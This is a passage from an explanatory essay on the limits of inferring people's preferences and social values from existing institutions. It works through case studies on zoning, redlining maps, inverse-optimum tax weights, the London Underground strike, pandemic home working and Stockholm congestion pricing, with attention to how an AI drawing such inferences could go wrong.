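Such rules restrict what people can choose, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Jonathan Levine, Aseem Inam and Gwo-Wei Torng (2005) compared Boston, which has many neighbourhoods where people can walk to shops and public transport, with Atlanta, which has few. They surveyed households in both regions about the kind of neighbourhood they preferred, asking them to trade one feature against another, and compared the answers with where the households lived. People who wanted a walkable neighbourhood were much more likely to live in one in Boston than in Atlanta.

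Suppose that 30 per cent of households in each of two regions want to live in a walkable neighbourhood, but only 10 per cent of the homes in one region are in such neighbourhoods, compared with 40 per cent in the other. In the region with fewer, at least two thirds of the households that want a walkable neighbourhood must live elsewhere. An AI that inferred preferences from addresses would estimate demand for walkable neighbourhoods in that region at 10 per cent or less and recommend more car-dependent suburbs. Building those suburbs would produce more addresses that seemed to confirm its estimate.

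People may exaggerate in surveys, because they can say they would like to walk to the shops without having to accept a smaller house. Levine and colleagues' trade-off questions reduce this problem but can't remove it. House prices offer a separate check. If walkable homes cost more than similar homes elsewhere, and the difference is greater than the extra cost of building them, then more people probably want them than the rules allow for. But prices are biased towards the preferences of people with more money or better access to loans.

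### Did the lending maps create the neighbourhoods they described?

The best-known maps in American housing history graded neighbourhoods by the risk of lending there, from A, in green, to D, in red. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that refinanced about a million mortgages after the Great Depression, drew them for 239 cities between 1935 and 1940. The maps gave rise to the word "redlining", which means refusing loans to people because of where they live. Nearly all Black homeowners lived in the red areas.

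House prices depend on what buyers can borrow as well as on what they want, so low prices in a red area don't necessarily show that few people wanted to live there. In an invented example, a family can spare $50 a month and borrow at 4.5 per cent interest. With a 15-year loan, it can offer about $6,500 for a house. If lenders give it only five years to repay, it can offer about $2,700, even though it wants the house just as much.

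In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder estimated how much the grades themselves changed neighbourhoods. They compared homes a few blocks apart, on opposite sides of a boundary between two grades. The two sides had often differed before the agency drew the line, so the researchers also studied similar places where the agency could have drawn a boundary but hadn't, and boundaries it seemed to have drawn for arbitrary reasons, such as closing off a shape.

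Areas with the lower grade on the lending maps later had lower house values and fewer homeowners. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps could account for 40 per cent of the difference in house values between C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and for 15 to 30 per cent of the differences in homeownership and in the share of Black residents. The effects weakened after 1970, perhaps because of new laws against discrimination in housing and lending.

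To study how the agency drew the maps, Fishback and colleagues matched almost 300,000 addresses in large northern cities to the censuses of 1930 and 1940. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, houses just inside a future D area were worth 9 per cent less than those just across the boundary in a C area. Black neighbourhoods were also worse off than white ones that received the same grade, whereas they should have been better off if the mapmakers had marked them down merely because of race. Most Black families lived well inside the D areas, where small changes to a boundary would not have changed their grade. Fishback and colleagues conclude that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black households in D areas.

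Both findings can be true, because a map can describe existing conditions accurately and still make them worse. Researchers disagree more sharply about whether lenders used these maps. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) found in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* that the HOLC had lent widely in poor and Black neighbourhoods. They also found that the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, had used its own method to exclude such neighbourhoods before the HOLC maps existed. Aaronson and colleagues accept that probably nobody will ever know how many private lenders saw the maps.

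In *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*, Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) tested the maps' effect without knowing who had seen them. The agency mapped only cities with more than 40,000 people, so Hynsjö and Perdoni trained a program to imitate its grades and used it to grade smaller cities. The program matched the agency's grades for more than 90 per cent of the neighbourhoods held back to test it. Red areas in the mapped cities had lower property values than areas the program graded red in the unmapped cities until the early 1980s, but the difference has since disappeared. This supports Aaronson and colleagues on the harm the maps did, although it comes from fairly small cities and may not hold for Chicago or Detroit. Other effects may remain. In *Historical Redlining and Disparities in Neighborhood Violence*, Mello and Cho (2026) attribute about 5 per cent of today's group differences in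 exposure to neighbourhood violence to redlining.

Even if the maps had changed nothing, they would be a poor record of where Black families wanted to live. Fishback and colleagues stress that low incomes and decades of discrimination had left those families with few other places to live. An AI could reproduce the maps perfectly from the 1930 census and still learn almost nothing about where the residents would have chosen to live.

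### How large is the error?

In some of these cases, an observer would be right about what people wanted but wrong about how strongly they wanted it. Most people did want cars, and the interstates probably benefited the average city household. The observer would go wrong by treating the average as everyone's view, or by treating choices people made while living with traffic as approval of it. For people beside a central highway, or for Black households as a group, the observer would probably be wrong even about what they wanted.

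Of the three policies, the lending maps come closest to giving a percentage for how much of an outcome an AI should not count as preference. If Aaronson and colleagues' estimate is right, the maps caused 40 per cent of the difference in house values between C and D areas. The other 60 per cent includes the effects of deed restrictions, lower wages and older refusals to lend, as well as real differences between the houses, so it doesn't measure how much less people wanted to live in D areas. That makes 40 per cent closer to a minimum for the share an AI should exclude.

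Where zoning restricts what can be built, true demand can be several times what an AI would infer from where people live, because nobody can move into a home that the rules never allowed. If 30 per cent of a region's households want a walkable neighbourhood and only 3 per cent of its homes are in one, the AI would underestimate demand at least tenfold. The error would disappear in a region that had built enough walkable neighbourhoods.

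## What do tax systems reveal about whose welfare counts?

Tax rules look like better evidence of a society's values than a highway or a zoning map, because they set out in figures who pays and who receives, legislatures revise them often, and parties fight elections over them. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) quotes Joe Biden's 2008 remark, "Show me your budget, and I will tell you what you value."

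Economists use the inverse-optimum method to infer how much a tax system counts each person's welfare. In ordinary tax theory, an economist assumes a set of welfare weights, which specify how much a gain to each person counts, and calculates the best tax schedule. The inverse-optimum method instead assumes that the government has already chosen the best schedule, and solves for the weights that would make it the best. This is much like inverse reinforcement learning with a government in place of Alice, and it is the most developed attempt to infer social values from an existing institution.

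### What an extra euro costs

Suppose a government gives one more euro to everyone who earns about €30,000. If nobody changed how much they worked, this would cost one euro per person. But some people who earn slightly more will work less to qualify and pay less tax, while some who earn slightly less will work more and pay more tax. If the first effect is larger, each euro might cost the government €1.20. A government that had set its taxes exactly as it wanted would also value that euro at €1.20, because if it valued the euro more, it would already have given these people more. The weight it places on each income group therefore equals the cost of giving that group one more euro.

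Jacobs and colleagues give a simple formula for the case where extra income doesn't itself make people work less, nobody starts or stops working because of taxes, and everyone's earnings respond equally to tax rates:

g(z) = 1 + e × h(z) × T′(z) / (1 − T′(z)) + e × z × T″(z) / (1 − T′(z))²

Here g(z) is the weight on people who earn z. A weight of 1 means the government values a euro in their pockets as much as a euro in its own budget. T′(z) is the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra euro that these people lose in tax and withdrawn benefits, and T″(z) is how quickly that rate rises with income. The response of income to tax, e, is the percentage by which earnings rise when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra euro. h(z) describes the shape of the income distribution. It is positive if people just above z earn more in total than people just below z, and negative if they earn less.

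The middle term accounts for people who would change their earnings to reach z. Where h is positive, those who would move down outweigh those who would move up, so the extra euro costs more and the implied weight is higher. The last term raises the weight further where tax rates rise with income, because the people who move down were paying a higher rate.

This formula gives a set of weights for almost any smooth income tax, even one that a legislature assembled at random, so finding the weights is not evidence that the government meant to apply them.

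### The top tax rate

At very high incomes the marginal rate is a constant, t, so the last term disappears. The shape of the distribution also settles down there, with h equal to −a, and the formula becomes

weight on top earners = 1 − a × e × t / (1 − t)

A smaller value of a means the distribution has a thicker upper tail, with more very high incomes. If a is 2, people above any high threshold earn on average twice that threshold.

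Suppose that a is 2, e is 0.25, and the government taxes earnings above €500,000 at 50 per cent. The people who pay this rate earn €1 million on average. Raising the rate by one percentage point would take another €5,000 from each of them if their earnings didn't change. But they would now keep 49 cents of an extra euro instead of 50, which is 2 per cent less, so their earnings would fall by half a per cent, or €5,000. The government would lose about €2,500 of tax on those earnings and gain only €2,500 overall. If it thinks 50 per cent is exactly right, it must value €5,000 for a top earner as much as €2,500 of its own revenue, which is a weight of 0.5.

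The weight depends heavily on e, even though the tax code and the income distribution stay the same:

| Response of income to tax (e) | Implied weight on top earners |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 |

A negative weight implies that the government would give up revenue to make rich people poorer, since a lower tax rate would leave them better off and also raise more money. It is more likely that the government has misjudged e.

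Economists don't know e precisely. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) cites a survey of the research that puts the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. In the example, the weight on top earners' welfare is 0.76 at the low end of that range and 0.20 at the high end.

Even the true value of e might mislead an AI, because legislators act on what they believe. Suppose they thought e was 0.5 when it was really 0.25, and chose a top rate of 50 per cent because they put no weight on top earners' gains. An AI that used the correct figure would infer a weight of 0.5. As with switching costs, the AI needs information that the record of decisions doesn't contain, in this case what legislators believed e to be.

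### Four Dutch parties

Before every national election since 1986, the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, a Dutch public agency, has calculated how the parties' programmes would affect incomes and public finances. The parties volunteer detailed plans and take them seriously. Of the measures in the coalition agreement after the 2012 election, 92 per cent had appeared in election programmes.

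Jacobs and colleagues analysed the 2002 plans of four parties: the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. They combined each plan with earnings data for 29,229 employees and used the agency's estimates of how people respond to taxes. The parties had seen these estimates and seldom disputed them, so there is much less doubt than usual about what the politicians believed.

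All four parties gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the two left-wing parties did so more strongly. But the weights rose from the working poor to about the 25th percentile of earnings and stayed high until about the median. If the weights represent values, every party thought that an extra euro mattered more to a middle-income earner than to a poor worker. At the top, the weights were close to zero, and in the existing tax system they were slightly negative. Jacobs and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming that people respond 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less to taxes. The weights still rose towards the middle in both cases, but those at the top were no longer negative when the assumed response was smaller.

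Some of the details are hard to interpret as anyone's values. The Socialist Party planned to end a child subsidy at an income of €90,000, so its implied weights suggest that it cared much more about families just below that income than about families just above it. It probably needed a cut-off somewhere. The Christian Democrats offered low-income families more help with rent, health care and children, but their implied weight on the poor didn't rise. Marginal tax rates under their plan were higher at the bottom and then fell quickly, and these two effects cancelled out in the formula. An AI that relied on the weights would have missed the party's deliberate change to help the poor.

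Jacobs and colleagues also found that the parties' weights differed little from those of the existing tax system. On a measure based on how much the weights vary, the Labour Party and the VVD departed from the existing system by 2 to 3 per cent, the Christian Democrats by 5 per cent and the Socialists by 14 per cent. Jacobs and colleagues call this a strong status quo bias, although the similarity alone doesn't show that anyone's attachment to the old system was irrational. A party that needs coalition partners has good reason not to propose a completely new tax code.

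The four rival Dutch parties all started from the same tax code and amended it, so their plans aren't four independent judgments. An AI that overlooks this might treat their agreement as stronger evidence of what Dutch society values than it is. The plans show what each party wanted to change in 2002, but much less about what it would have designed if the country had no tax code.

### Why "political weights"?

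Jacobs and colleagues call their results political weights to avoid suggesting that the parties were maximising social welfare. These are mathematically the same as welfare weights, but a party may favour middle-income earners because it wants the votes of such a large group, or because it expects to negotiate with parties that represent them. Organised groups may also block reforms that would cost them money.

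We can't tell these motives apart from concern for people's welfare by looking at the tax code. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the implied weights are 1.0 for a poor worker and 1.2 for a middle-income earner. The parties might believe that an extra euro does slightly more good for the middle-income earner. Or they might believe that it does twice as much good for the poor worker, but give the middle-income earner 2.4 times as much influence. Either way, the taxes are the same, as with the road in the district of a hundred people.

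Some of the other explanations don't involve votes. Parties may keep taxes on low earnings down because they think work is good for people. They may tax very high pay heavily because they think such pay encourages wasteful competition for status. Politicians may also confuse marginal with average tax rates, and Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the weights would then not reveal what the parties want.

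### A price instead of a value

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, gives the same kind of weight another interpretation, as the price of moving money between income groups through the tax system. This interpretation doesn't involve anyone's values. It requires only an estimate of what a small tax cut for each group would cost after people respond to it, so it holds even if the tax schedule isn't optimal or deliberate.

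Hendren estimated these prices from all American income tax returns for 2012, assuming a taxable income elasticity of 0.3 for most taxpayers. Giving a dollar to people at the bottom costs the government about $1.15, partly because some of them reduce their earnings to qualify for more support. Giving a dollar to people at the top costs about $0.65, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more and pay some of it back in tax. Taking a dollar from the poor could therefore provide about $1.77 for the rich (1.15/0.65), while taking a dollar from the rich could provide only about $0.57 for the poor.

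Suppose that a new policy would bring the rich $1.50 for every dollar it cost the poor. The total gain is positive, but the government could do better by changing taxes, since the same dollar from the poor would then bring the rich $1.77. Hendren's weights correctly count the policy as inefficient:

1.50 × 0.65 − 1 × 1.15 = −0.175

An AI could use this result without deciding how much anyone's welfare should count, because it compares two ways of achieving the same thing.

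The figure of 1.77 would also be the ratio of welfare weights in a country that had chosen its taxes freely and got them exactly right. Similarly, someone who can buy as many apples as they like at 50 cents each will stop when another apple is worth about 50 cents to them, so the price shows what the last apple was worth to them. The price doesn't show what apples are worth to someone who was given a bag of them. Each legislature inherits most of its tax code and changes a small part, so it is somewhere between the buyer and the recipient.

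Hendren's weights mostly fall as income rises but go up again in the top 1 per cent, which favours the price interpretation. If the weights reflected values, this rise would mean that Americans care more about an extra dollar for the very rich than for the upper middle class. Hendren explains the rise by a change in the shape of the income distribution near the top, and notes that it disappears if the very rich respond somewhat more strongly to taxes. Hendren also warns that the weights are "not structural", meaning they can change with the tax code and between countries.

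### Did Americans change their minds in 1986?

Lockwood and Weinzierl took the other interpretation seriously and tried to infer the country's values from American taxes between 1979 and 2010. They reasonably expected taxes to reflect those values because Americans constantly debate the top income tax rate, often in presidential elections, which should make it harder for narrow interests to control than the route of a road.

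Assuming a response of 0.3, they found that the weight on the top 1 per cent was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, where 1 is the average for the whole population. The weights were also nearly equal for everyone up to the 80th percentile. Economists usually assume a much lower weight for the top 1 per cent. On one standard assumption, an extra dollar for a family in that group in 2007 was worth 3.9 per cent as much as an extra dollar for the median family.

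Lockwood and Weinzierl argue that at least one of three common beliefs must therefore be wrong. These are that tax policy broadly reflects what the public wants, that people think taxes discourage work about as much as economists estimate, and that people put little weight on extra money for the rich. Rejecting only the second would mean supposing that Americans think e is 1 or more, and Lockwood and Weinzierl found no good evidence of that. The remaining explanations are that the public cares more about the rich than economists assume, or that the political process favours the rich. Polls seem to support the political explanation, since a large majority of Americans say that high earners should pay more. But in Lockwood and Weinzierl's own survey, the answers seemed to depend on what information people received first, and the two economists concluded that the existing data couldn't settle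 the matter.

The weight on top earners also rose sharply after the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut the top rate on earned income from 50 to 28 per cent. Americans may have become more sympathetic to the rich within a few years. But the reform also removed many deductions, and high earners may never have faced an effective rate of 50 per cent. If they didn't, Americans' values may have stayed the same while the published rates came closer to reflecting them.

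An AI's advice would depend on which year's taxes it had learned from. Lockwood and Weinzierl calculated how much of the economic growth since 1979 Americans would have given up for all incomes to grow at the same rate. The answer is 4.3 per cent using the welfare weights implied by taxes in 2010, and about three times as much using those from 1980.

Comparisons between countries can mislead in a similar way. The Dutch income distribution has a thinner upper tail than the American one, so *a* is about 3.2 in the Netherlands and 1.5 in the United States. If both countries had a top rate of 50 per cent and an *e* of 0.25, the implied weight on top earners would be about 0.21 in the Netherlands and 0.63 in the United States. If voters in both countries had chosen 50 per cent only because half seemed a fair share, an AI would wrongly infer that the Dutch cared much less about the rich.

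Weights can represent such views about fairness, as Saez and Stantcheva (2013) argue in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*. But weights that do this no longer measure how much an extra euro benefits the person who receives it.

### Better models, different weights

More realistic models of how people respond to taxes have made the calculations more convincing, but the results are no easier to interpret. In *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, Isaak and Jessen (2023) simulated the responses directly instead of using the formula. Using data on 12,911 German households, they simulated giving an extra €100 a year to one percentile of the income distribution at a time, predicted how everyone's working hours would change, and added up the cost to the government.

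Isaak and Jessen found a weight of about 2.9 for the poorest percentile and 2.0 around the tenth, which is roughly twice the weight at the median. The weights rose slightly between the 25th and 35th percentiles, as they had in the Netherlands, but the weight on the working poor was no longer far below the weight on the middle. Isaak and Jessen attribute this partly to their model, which allows large changes in working hours, such as when one partner in a couple stops working. Allowing for these changes raises the estimated cost of a tax cut for the working poor, and therefore the weight on them.

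Middle-income couples also had higher weights than single people, because a tax cut for a couple often leads the second earner to work less. An AI that treated these weights as values would conclude that Germans care more about married people than single people, even though the difference comes from the cost of a tax cut. In the latest version of their work, Isaak and Jessen (2026) still describe tax systems as containing implicit judgments about how society values extra consumption.

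Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, calculated the welfare weights implied by the American income tax under several models. In the simplest model, as in earlier research, the weights fell as income rose, and no small reform could benefit everyone. The weights varied much less with income when the model included obstacles to changing one's income, or the effect of taxes on wages. Adding property taxes made some weights negative, which means that a reform could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

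They also proved that some tax systems don't fit any set of weights. Suppose that people differ only in their earning ability, but the government taxes both income and savings. The weights that would justify the income tax may differ from those that would justify the savings tax. In that case, no single set of values can explain both taxes, even if it includes a wish to harm some people. This mismatch could be a useful warning to an AI that the system came from separate decisions or a compromise. An AI that looked only at the income tax would find weights that fit it and miss the warning.

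Another recent paper, *The Welfare of Nations* (Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues, 2025), tries to model the politics explicitly. It assumes that people with different life experiences hold different views about whose welfare the government should value. The government's objective combines these views, giving each group's view a political weight. The paper estimates this objective from public debt and taxes on labour, capital and consumption. The model separates people's views from their political influence, as an AI would need to do. But tax rates alone can't distinguish the two, so the method needs further assumptions or evidence.

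### Using the weights

If an AI inferred welfare weights from today's tax code and then used them to look for small tax changes that would improve matters, it would find none, for the same reason that the gridworld robot stood still. To recommend a different tax schedule, it would need either evidence that the government had misjudged how people respond to taxes or weights from another source, and choosing those weights is partly a moral decision.

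The weights are more likely to do harm when an AI applies them to other decisions. Suppose a city can put a clinic in a rich district or a poor one, and the residents of either would value it at $1 million. With Hendren's weights, the clinic counts for $650,000 in the rich district and $1.15 million in the poor one, so the AI recommends the poor district. It would recommend the rich district if the residents there valued the clinic at $2 million, because the weighted value would then be $1.3 million.

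That advice is sound if the city can compensate the poor district through the tax system and intends to. If the city doesn't compensate it, the AI has used the cost of moving money to measure how much poor people's health matters. And if the weight on the rich is as high as 0.65 because they had more influence over taxes, the AI has also given them more influence over where the city builds its clinics.

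## What do people choose after the status quo is interrupted?

Nobody can suspend a country's tax code for a week to see which taxes people bring back. But strikes, lockdowns and trial schemes do interrupt smaller arrangements, and when they end, people have to decide whether to go back. In the lock-in example, a city tended to keep an arrangement if d + c was positive, where d was its advantage over the alternative and c was the cost of switching. An interruption makes everyone bear c at once, whether they want to or not. Afterwards, they return if

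d > k

where k is the cost of going back. If k is close to zero, the choice depends only on d. People who return probably wanted the old arrangement. Those who don't return had probably kept to it out of habit, because they didn't know of anything better, or because they couldn't change unless others did too.

Going back is sometimes hard, so a family that moved to the country while the office was closed may miss the office and still not return to it. Going back can be weak evidence of what people prefer if the interruption was too short or unpleasant to give the alternative a fair trial. And people sometimes return mainly because they expect others to, as may have happened in the centre of Hiroshima.

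### A strike on the London Underground

Commuters can easily change routes and change back, so a transport strike comes close to the ideal case. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike by London Underground staff closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records to examine what commuters did once every station had reopened. It follows 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day for four weeks and on at least one day of the strike.

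Larcom and colleagues defined each commuter's usual journey as their most common pair of entry and exit stations before the strike. They compared people whom the strike had forced to change their journey with people who had carried on as normal. The records don't show where passengers changed trains, so nobody can say exactly who belonged in the first group, and they tried several definitions of it.

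| Commuters counted as forced to change | Extra fall in use of the usual journey | Extra share of the most regular commuters who had switched by 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Those who made a different journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Those whose usual first or last station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Those whose journey became at least 20% longer or shorter | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

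The last column covers 6,946 people who made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike. Larcom and colleagues prefer the top row because the other definitions put many people who had to change routes into the comparison group. But someone who readily finds another route during a strike may be more likely to change routes for other reasons, so 5 per cent could be too high.

The Underground map seems to be one reason these commuters hadn't found the better route earlier. It shows how the lines connect but distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square, for example, are only 260 metres apart, yet many people take the train between them. Larcom and colleagues compared real distances with distances on the map around each station. In most versions of their analysis, commuters from areas that the map distorted more were less likely to go back to their old journeys. They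 found weaker evidence that people who had been using slow lines were also more likely to switch.

Larcom and colleagues doubt that the effort of trying a new route and the risk of being late for work explain why commuters hadn't looked for a better one. The commuters who had to change saved an average of about 20 seconds each way, counting those who went back to their old route and saved nothing. Larcom and colleagues value that saving at about £380 over four years. A commuter who weighed costs and benefits correctly would therefore have avoided trying another route only if a single day's trial cost more than £380.

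That calculation relies on research into commuting and life satisfaction and values an hour saved at roughly £36. At £10 an hour, the saving would be worth about £105, which is still a lot to pay to avoid one unfamiliar journey. In their 2017 published version, Larcom and colleagues say more cautiously that search costs alone are unlikely to be the explanation.

Even on the highest estimate, about 95 per cent of the commuters who had to change went back to their usual journey. An AI that had inferred from the card records that people preferred their usual routes would have been right about most of them, at least when those routes are compared with the alternatives they tried. But they had tried only one or two, on a crowded network with fewer trains, so some may have missed a route they would have liked.

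### Working from home

Working from home is harder to start alone. Suppose each member of a team of ten would rather work from home on Fridays if at least seven of the others did too, but would otherwise rather come in than join a meeting by video. Then, whether everyone comes in or everyone stays at home, nobody wants to be the first to switch. The team could keep coming in every Friday for years even if all ten would prefer for everyone to work from home.

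The pandemic moved whole teams to working from home at once. In *A new equilibrium*, Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025) studied its lasting effects in Australia. After a national lockdown in early 2020, local outbreaks kept Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory under restrictions for an average of 143 more days than the rest of the country. The researchers compared office workers in these places with those elsewhere in Australia, using a survey that had asked about working from home since 2002.

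From 2002 to 2019, workers in the states that later had long lockdowns worked nearly the same share of their hours at home as workers elsewhere, and the share was still below 10 per cent in 2019. By 2021 it had reached 59 per cent in the states with long lockdowns and 23 per cent elsewhere. Ketter and colleagues estimate that the extra lockdowns raised the share by 28 percentage points in 2020 and 2021, and that 10 points of this increase remained in 2022 and 2023.

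About half of the increase in people who did any work at home lasted, but only 11 per cent of the increase in people who never went to the office did. The lasting effect was larger where lockdowns had been longer. It was 12 points in Victoria, which had 206 extra days of lockdown, 9 points in New South Wales, which had 90, and too small to distinguish from zero in the Capital Territory, which had 46.

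By 2023, different lockdowns had given office workers in Melbourne and Brisbane different working habits, and probably different preferences too. An AI comparing the two cities that year might infer that Melbourne's office workers had always cared more about working at home, but the earlier surveys don't support this. Fear of infection is a less convincing explanation than the lockdowns. People in the states with long lockdowns were more anxious about the virus, but their health was no worse, and their spending on restaurant meals and travel had recovered.

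The lockdowns ended the lock-in to office work, but they also made it harder to go back. The persistence of home working therefore doesn't prove that people had never wanted to be in the office. Employers gave up office space, and vacancy rates in the central business districts of the states with long lockdowns rose to about three and a half times their earlier level. Workers who moved house in those states settled about 38 kilometres further from the city centre than movers elsewhere, and some of them may now work from home because the commute is so long.

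It is also hard to tell why most fully remote workers returned. They may have missed their colleagues, or their managers may have called them back. Before the pandemic, permission to work from home depended partly on status. *Who still works from home* finds that home working in Australia was concentrated among supervisors and long-serving staff, and spread to others during the lockdowns. Junior staff therefore went in to work in 2019 partly because they were less able to get permission to stay home.

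### Stockholm changes its mind

In both of these cases, researchers had to infer what people wanted from what they did. In Stockholm, pollsters also asked people directly. In January 2006, the city began a trial charge for driving into or out of its centre, which the Green party had made a condition of supporting the national government. The mayor had promised not to introduce such a charge, and most residents opposed it. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) brings together six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge.

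| Year of survey | Situation | Would vote yes, excluding the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Trial about to start | 34% |
| 2006 | Trial under way | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge now permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge in place | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge in place | 68% |

Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about 22 per cent during the trial. The city then switched the charge off, and TransportXtra reports that traffic almost returned to its old level. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent voted to bring the charge back. Support for free driving had fallen, but an observer who had only the traffic counts would have concluded that the trial changed nothing. A person may drive when there is no charge and still prefer that everyone, including themselves, should have to pay.

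One explanation for the change in opinion is that people learned that the charge worked. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) gave people a questionnaire before and after the trial. Afterwards, respondents thought the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more than they had expected, and had cost them less. Schuitema and colleagues conclude that acceptance rose because people had experienced the benefits.

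Eliasson accepts that people who believe in the benefits are more likely to support the charge, but doubts that changes in this belief explain much of the shift. Belief that the charge reduced congestion rose only modestly in 2006. By 2011 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support had more than tripled from its lowest point. These surveys could have missed other benefits, such as easier parking, and people's relief that the charge was less of a nuisance than they had feared. But relief can't easily explain why people without cars also changed their minds.

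Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. People who often paid the charge supported it less than others in every survey that recorded how often respondents drove into the centre. But their support also rose, from 15 per cent at its lowest to 53 per cent in 2011. The fall in support before the trial was largest among people who didn't expect to pay.

Eliasson's explanation is that most people had no firm opinion about congestion charges, so they judged this one by what it reminded them of. During the fierce debate before the trial, many associated it with taxes and broken promises. Later it became an ordinary traffic measure that every party accepted. The share of favourable newspaper articles rose from 3 to 42 per cent once the trial began, although journalists may have been following public opinion as well as leading it.

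Other researchers put more weight on the charge simply having become the status quo. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) studied a similar change in Gothenburg, which introduced its charge in 2013, and found that larger-than-expected benefits explained none of it. In *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, Hess and Börjesson (2019) compared four cities and concluded that people tend to accept whatever situation they are in. Voters who have never lived with a charge usually reject it. More than 70 per cent voted against one in Edinburgh in 2005 and in Manchester in 2008, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*.

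How an AI should use the surveys depends on which explanation is right. If residents learned something from the trial, their 2011 opinion is better informed than their 2005 opinion and deserves more weight. If they merely got used to the charge, the later opinion is no better evidence of what they would choose afresh.

Asking people why they changed their minds may not settle it. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When a 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13 per cent said so. Drivers didn't notice much of the change in their own behaviour either. Their answers implied they had cut their trips across the boundary by 5 to 10 per cent, but private trips had fallen by about 30 per cent.

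### The pull of the status quo

Status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for what already exists, is easier to study in an experiment. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published the best-known experiments in 1988. In one, they told some participants to imagine they had inherited money and asked them to choose among several investments. Others had the same options but were told that most of the money was already in one of them, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Participants chose an investment more often when most of the money was already in it.

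Because Samuelson and Zeckhauser made the switching cost negligible and chose which option was the existing one, neither cost nor experience could explain the difference. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) reports that 486 students took part in the original experiments. It also reports that a recent attempt to replicate four of the scenarios found strong support for the bias in three. Pilli and Nallur had a chatbot present three scenarios to 756 people. After a simple conversation, the results matched earlier research in two of the three. An AI that asks people about their preferences therefore has to be careful about which option it describes as the current one.

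A rough calculation shows how strong the bias would have to be to explain the whole change in Stockholm. Let p be the residents' underlying preference for the charge and b the pull of the status quo, which works against the charge before the trial and for it afterwards. On the log-odds scale from the lock-in example,

before the trial (34% in favour): p − b = −0.66

in 2011 (68% in favour): p + b = 0.75

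This gives a p of about 0.05, so without any pull from the status quo 51 per cent would have voted yes. Using the 43 per cent from 2004 as the first figure raises that to 56 per cent. Both results assume that nothing else changed and that the pull was equally strong in both directions, which is unlikely after such a heated campaign. But they suggest that an almost evenly divided city could still produce a large majority for whichever arrangement it had.

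People's preference for the status quo may also turn them against later changes to the charge. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Sweden declined slightly after the authorities revised the systems. Residents may have disliked any change to the version they were used to, or they may have had good reasons to dislike the new one.

### When wants adapt

Status quo bias affects how people choose between options, but their wants can also change to fit the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he used the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate it. The fox's taste changes only because the grapes are out of reach, and the fox neither chooses nor notices the change.

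Elster also suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose someone moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer city life. If they still prefer it after moving back, they have probably learned something about cities. If they soon prefer the country again, they may simply like whatever they have. Stockholm ran a brief version of this test when it switched off the charge before the referendum. Support in the vote was the same as during the trial, which favours learning. But the charge had been off only briefly, and many voters may still have thought of it as the status quo.

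The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people in lasting poverty or subordination, who may learn to want little because wanting more would bring disappointment. He cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen had no reason to think the widows were healthier. An AI that allocated doctors according to these answers would have favored the widowers.

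In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a poor part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation and what they could ask for. They then began to demand water and electricity from local officials. As with the miners in Gaventa's valley, it is hard to know whether the programme created a new want or made an old one seem worth expressing.

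Because people adapt to the status quo, asking them whether an inference from it is right is a less reliable check. Surveys showed that most Stockholm residents wanted free roads in 2005, when the roads were free, and wanted a road charge in 2011, when the city had one. Each survey would have confirmed the AI's conclusion, because the existing arrangement had influenced the answers. Agreement between a city's arrangements and its opinion polls is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. It would be strongest where people had recently lived under both arrangements, as Stockholm's residents had in 2006.

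### Who decides that a want is adaptive?

Calling a want adaptive can also be a way to dismiss it. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often assume that they have just lowered their expectations. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to show, that disability makes a life worse. Without that assumption, their reports look like ordinary testimony from people who know their own lives.

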